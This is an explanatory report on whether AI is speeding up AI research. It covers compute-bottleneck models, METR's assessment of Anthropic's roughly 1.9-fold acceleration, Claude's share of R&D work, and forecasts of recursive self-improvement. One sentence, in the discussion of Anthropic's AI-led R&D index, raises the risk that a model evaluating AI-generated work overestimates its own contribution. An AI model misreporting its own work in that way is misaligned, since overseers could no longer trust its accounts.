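R = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, this simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. With K held at 1, ten times as much labour raises R to 20/11, or about 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 200/101, or about 1.98. Research effort can therefore no more than double, however much labour AI supplies.

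The result changes a great deal with σ:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

The second column matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 30. So even when compute is a bottleneck in the economist's sense, progress may speed up a lot before the bottleneck takes full effect. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly labour and compute depend on each other.

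In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the growth model's condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, r must still be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must be above 2, because only half of the research effort grows with the AI workforce.

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth eventually slows unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

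They also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as a result. They got two conflicting answers:

- **Counting all research compute**, σ is 2.58, so AI labour could largely replace compute.
- **Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models**, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

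The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Relative to wages, a unit of compute cost less each year, while a full-size experiment cost more. Wages fell as a share of spending in both cases. If companies spent a larger share on compute as it got cheaper, they were replacing labour with it, but if they spent a larger share on experiments even as those got more expensive, they couldn't replace them with labour.

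The data are too weak to decide between the two. They consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff figures include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The largest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

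Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. That would make research compute nine times as large as training compute, rather than a third as large. The two figures may not cover the same things, and a wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

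Much of the disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be. One argument against the compute limit is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Because both inputs double, the condition is again r above 1, even if neither input can replace the other. This argument fails if experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, because developers will use the efficiency gain to improve that model, and testing an improvement to it will take as much compute as before.

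Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI systems make these predictions more reliable, each chip will support more useful experiments, which would relax the limit. But the systems would also have to identify gains that shrink at large scale or appear only there.

To measure σ better, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary how much researcher time and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. They admit this would be expensive. A cheap alternative would be to ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

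### Training time and data

Training a large model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations of models. In the example with r at 1.25, the eleventh doubling of software takes three months, so a company that had to train a new model for every doubling could not speed up after that. A single new model might bring more than one doubling, so progress could still be extremely fast. But Ord shows that growth cannot go to infinity, as it does in the simple model, unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

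Chan and colleagues point to two possible ways to reduce the wait. Developers can keep improving the same model after its initial training, and they can train more efficiently so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. It is unclear how much either can help. An agent that only edits its own harness avoids the wait, but experiments with such agents suggest that the model inside soon limits what they can do.

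Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Models can partly make up for this by training on their own attempts at problems once those attempts have been checked, as they do in mathematics. This could also work for much of AI research, where an agent can test a change and measure the result, but less well in fields that depend on laboratory experiments.

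### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, of METR, and his colleagues have made the most direct attempt to compare today's AI with the threshold for acceleration. They ask whether AI progress would speed up if companies stopped adding staff and compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

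The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below 15%.

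At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency would multiply research effort by about 1.5 instead of 2. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling would then take about 35% longer than the last, unless companies kept adding staff and compute. So AI already contributes to its own progress, but on these figures not enough to make progress accelerate without more staff and compute.

This conclusion is sensitive to r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. If r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, slightly less than the estimated gain. But if the engineers' true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the estimate falls to about 4% per point, and r would have to be above 3.5 for the gain to exceed the threshold. The result is better evidence that the loop is not far above the threshold than that it is well below it.

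The gain per point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly have helped with research at all. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers rely much more on AI, but it doesn't measure any increase in their discoveries. Chan and colleagues also believe that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

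Crossing the threshold might not affect the rest of the economy much at first. AI could improve faster at making algorithms more efficient than at other work, because those results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still spread, for instance if an AI system working only to raise a benchmark score found a way for models to learn from much less data.

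A slower feedback loop runs through money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips allow more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because it takes longer. It may also face other limits, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

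AI companies hold most of the figures that would make the calculation more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The last figure would help separate new ideas from faster work, which a survey of engineers' productivity cannot do.

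## How much AI now speeds up AI research at the leading companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of the figures that AI companies usually keep private. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The factor doesn't show what caused the change, so METR estimated AI's share separately.

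### METR's access to Anthropic

A small METR team worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. It saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers. Anthropic also provided internal surveys, counts of the code its staff produced, and its spending on AI agents. The team interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews did not cover some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

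METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and team members still disagree about some of it.

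Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Fast progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which finding would have helped the company.

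### An acceleration factor of 1.9

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR's figure is higher than the factor of 1.7 Anthropic estimated when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi says the internal models overturn the claim that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, though that claim would be valid based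 on public models alone.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks and whose models it includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the lower and upper figures:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
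| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |

A speedup factor of 1.1 would mean about 13 months of progress in a year, which hardly anyone would notice. The confidence interval doesn't go that low because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, not the uncertainty from choosing between analyses.

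The drop to 1.4 may have to do with the period before October 2025. METR gives several reasons its estimate could be too high, including that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. In that case, part of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up to its competitors' pace.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's reference period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so reasoning models are unlikely to explain all of the later change.

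Another doubt is that the index relies on tasks with checkable answers. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks and is less sure about broader ones. A model that solves twice as many test problems isn't necessarily better at choosing experiments, and the agents that worked on two unpublished research questions chose theirs badly. But METR also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world abilities.

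### AI's share of the acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the factor would be about 1.2. If the true factor is 1.4, AI contributes only about 0.3 of the extra 0.4.

METR is confident that compute can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up, because the company's training compute kept growing but no faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez considers whether a burst of hiring, a large new source of data, or a research breakthrough could explain it instead. Any of these may have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. A single breakthrough, for example, would produce a one-off gain.

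METR thinks that such causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. So although the overall factor looks fairly steady, its causes have probably changed over the year. The material that Anthropic removed includes the reasoning behind the 80%, so this is the hardest of METR's main figures for others to check.

### Helping researchers and doing research

Anthropic told METR that its research is speeding up "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions". METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". The acceleration is therefore mainly evidence that AI speeds up research under human direction, not that AI systems invent better ways to train AI.

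Anthropic's own figures fit this description. In September 2026 it published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. The levels and August figures below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*:

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
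| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and installs a solution | None |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February and has risen very fast since, but a person still chooses the task at that level and can step in. A task Claude leads could be anything from rerunning an old experiment to trying a new learning rule, and the index counts both as research and development.

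The 26% is also too small to explain a large speed-up by itself. If the shares roughly match working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Any further gain has to come from the larger group of tasks that people and AI do together.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that overestimated its own contribution would inflate the reported share.

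Neither the 26% nor METR's 80% measures how many advances began with an idea from Claude, but the company's internal records might show this. METR had access to records that credit progress to particular staff members, and to documents about autonomous research contributions.

### What researchers report about their own productivity

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

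METR had objected to this kind of evidence before, in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). It criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

The warning comes partly from METR's own experiments with software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer to finish a task when they used AI. In February, METR (2026) reported a later round in which developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both of these estimates are compatible with no effect. The true speedup could also be much larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR had already found such reports quite unreliable.

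Productivity estimates are hard to interpret partly because they can measure either speed or value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value people produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but if the chart was worth making only because it took so little time, the gain in value is small. An answer of 12 in a Slack poll could refer to either speed or value.

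The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models to argue that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He notes that others at METR disagree.

In a simple model where code has a weight of one third in producing research and nothing else changes, eight times as much code only doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. This assumes each line is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and research output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

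### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July 2026 version. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

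In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

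By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's central estimate is a factor of 1.9, just under the threshold of 2, but the policy also counts what the company expects to happen next.

The choice of reference period could decide where Anthropic stands against the policy. METR compares current progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI was much help. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the speedup as the policy measures it would be lower. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis, including how it compares with the policy.

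### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

1. **Algorithms.** Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 times to allow for causes other than AI.
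2. **Labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up of labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's best guess is about 10 times.

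If algorithms accounted for a share s of earlier progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total rate of progress. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds.

The same method shows how much depends on METR's estimate. The next table gives AI 80% of each acceleration, keeps s between a half and two-thirds, and stops before the third step:

| Overall acceleration factor | Speed-up of algorithms due to AI | Labour needed |
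|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.9 | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 3 | 3.4 to 4.2 times | 12 to 18 times |

If the estimate that includes other companies is the correct one, AI may have at most doubled or tripled how much Anthropic's researchers get done. That is a large effect, but far less than a tenfold increase.

Cotra uses "10 times" to mean that each researcher does everything ten times faster, as if ten days passed for them in every ordinary day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. She points out that her figure is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match is only slight support because METR puts so little weight on those polls.

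The second step assumes that compute moderately limits research. Under the tightest limit considered earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could double research effort. If METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share, that limit is probably too tight, unless Anthropic also sharply increased the compute it uses for experiments.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

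METR's finding surprised well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several forecasters have since worked out what would happen if the trend continued:

- Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including those behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.
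- In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on automation. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.
- OpenAI says that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. This is a company's target for its own product, so it says more about OpenAI's plans than about the pace of progress.

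Extrapolations like Todd's depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through Anthropic's two published figures, 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points is already above 90% in February 2027. The last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, which neither curve accounts for.

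The main disagreement about the pace of progress is whether the acceleration factor stays near 2 or keeps rising. If it stays at 2, each year brings as much progress as two years did at the old pace. Suppose instead that the pace doubles each time Anthropic completes another two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next takes 6, and the one after takes 3. After 21 months, the company has made six years' worth of progress, compared with three and a half if the factor stays at 2.

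METR's measurements don't yet show whether progress is on an upward curve or has changed from one steady pace to another. According to Rodriguez, the line through Anthropic's scores becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, but a single bend like that could fit either pattern. METR says that some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and that it may be giving this too little weight.

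Cotra's third step gives a reason to expect more acceleration. If ideas are getting harder to find but the pace has held up for a year, AI's contribution must have been growing throughout. The Slack polls also show this growth, though they may not be reliable. Whether it is fast enough to raise the pace further depends on the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which AI had not yet reached by their rough figures.

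METR found no evidence of a limit that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although people who expect a slowdown usually argue that something will run out, such as compute for experiments, data or easy ideas. METR's view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't see which limits METR considered or why it dismissed them.
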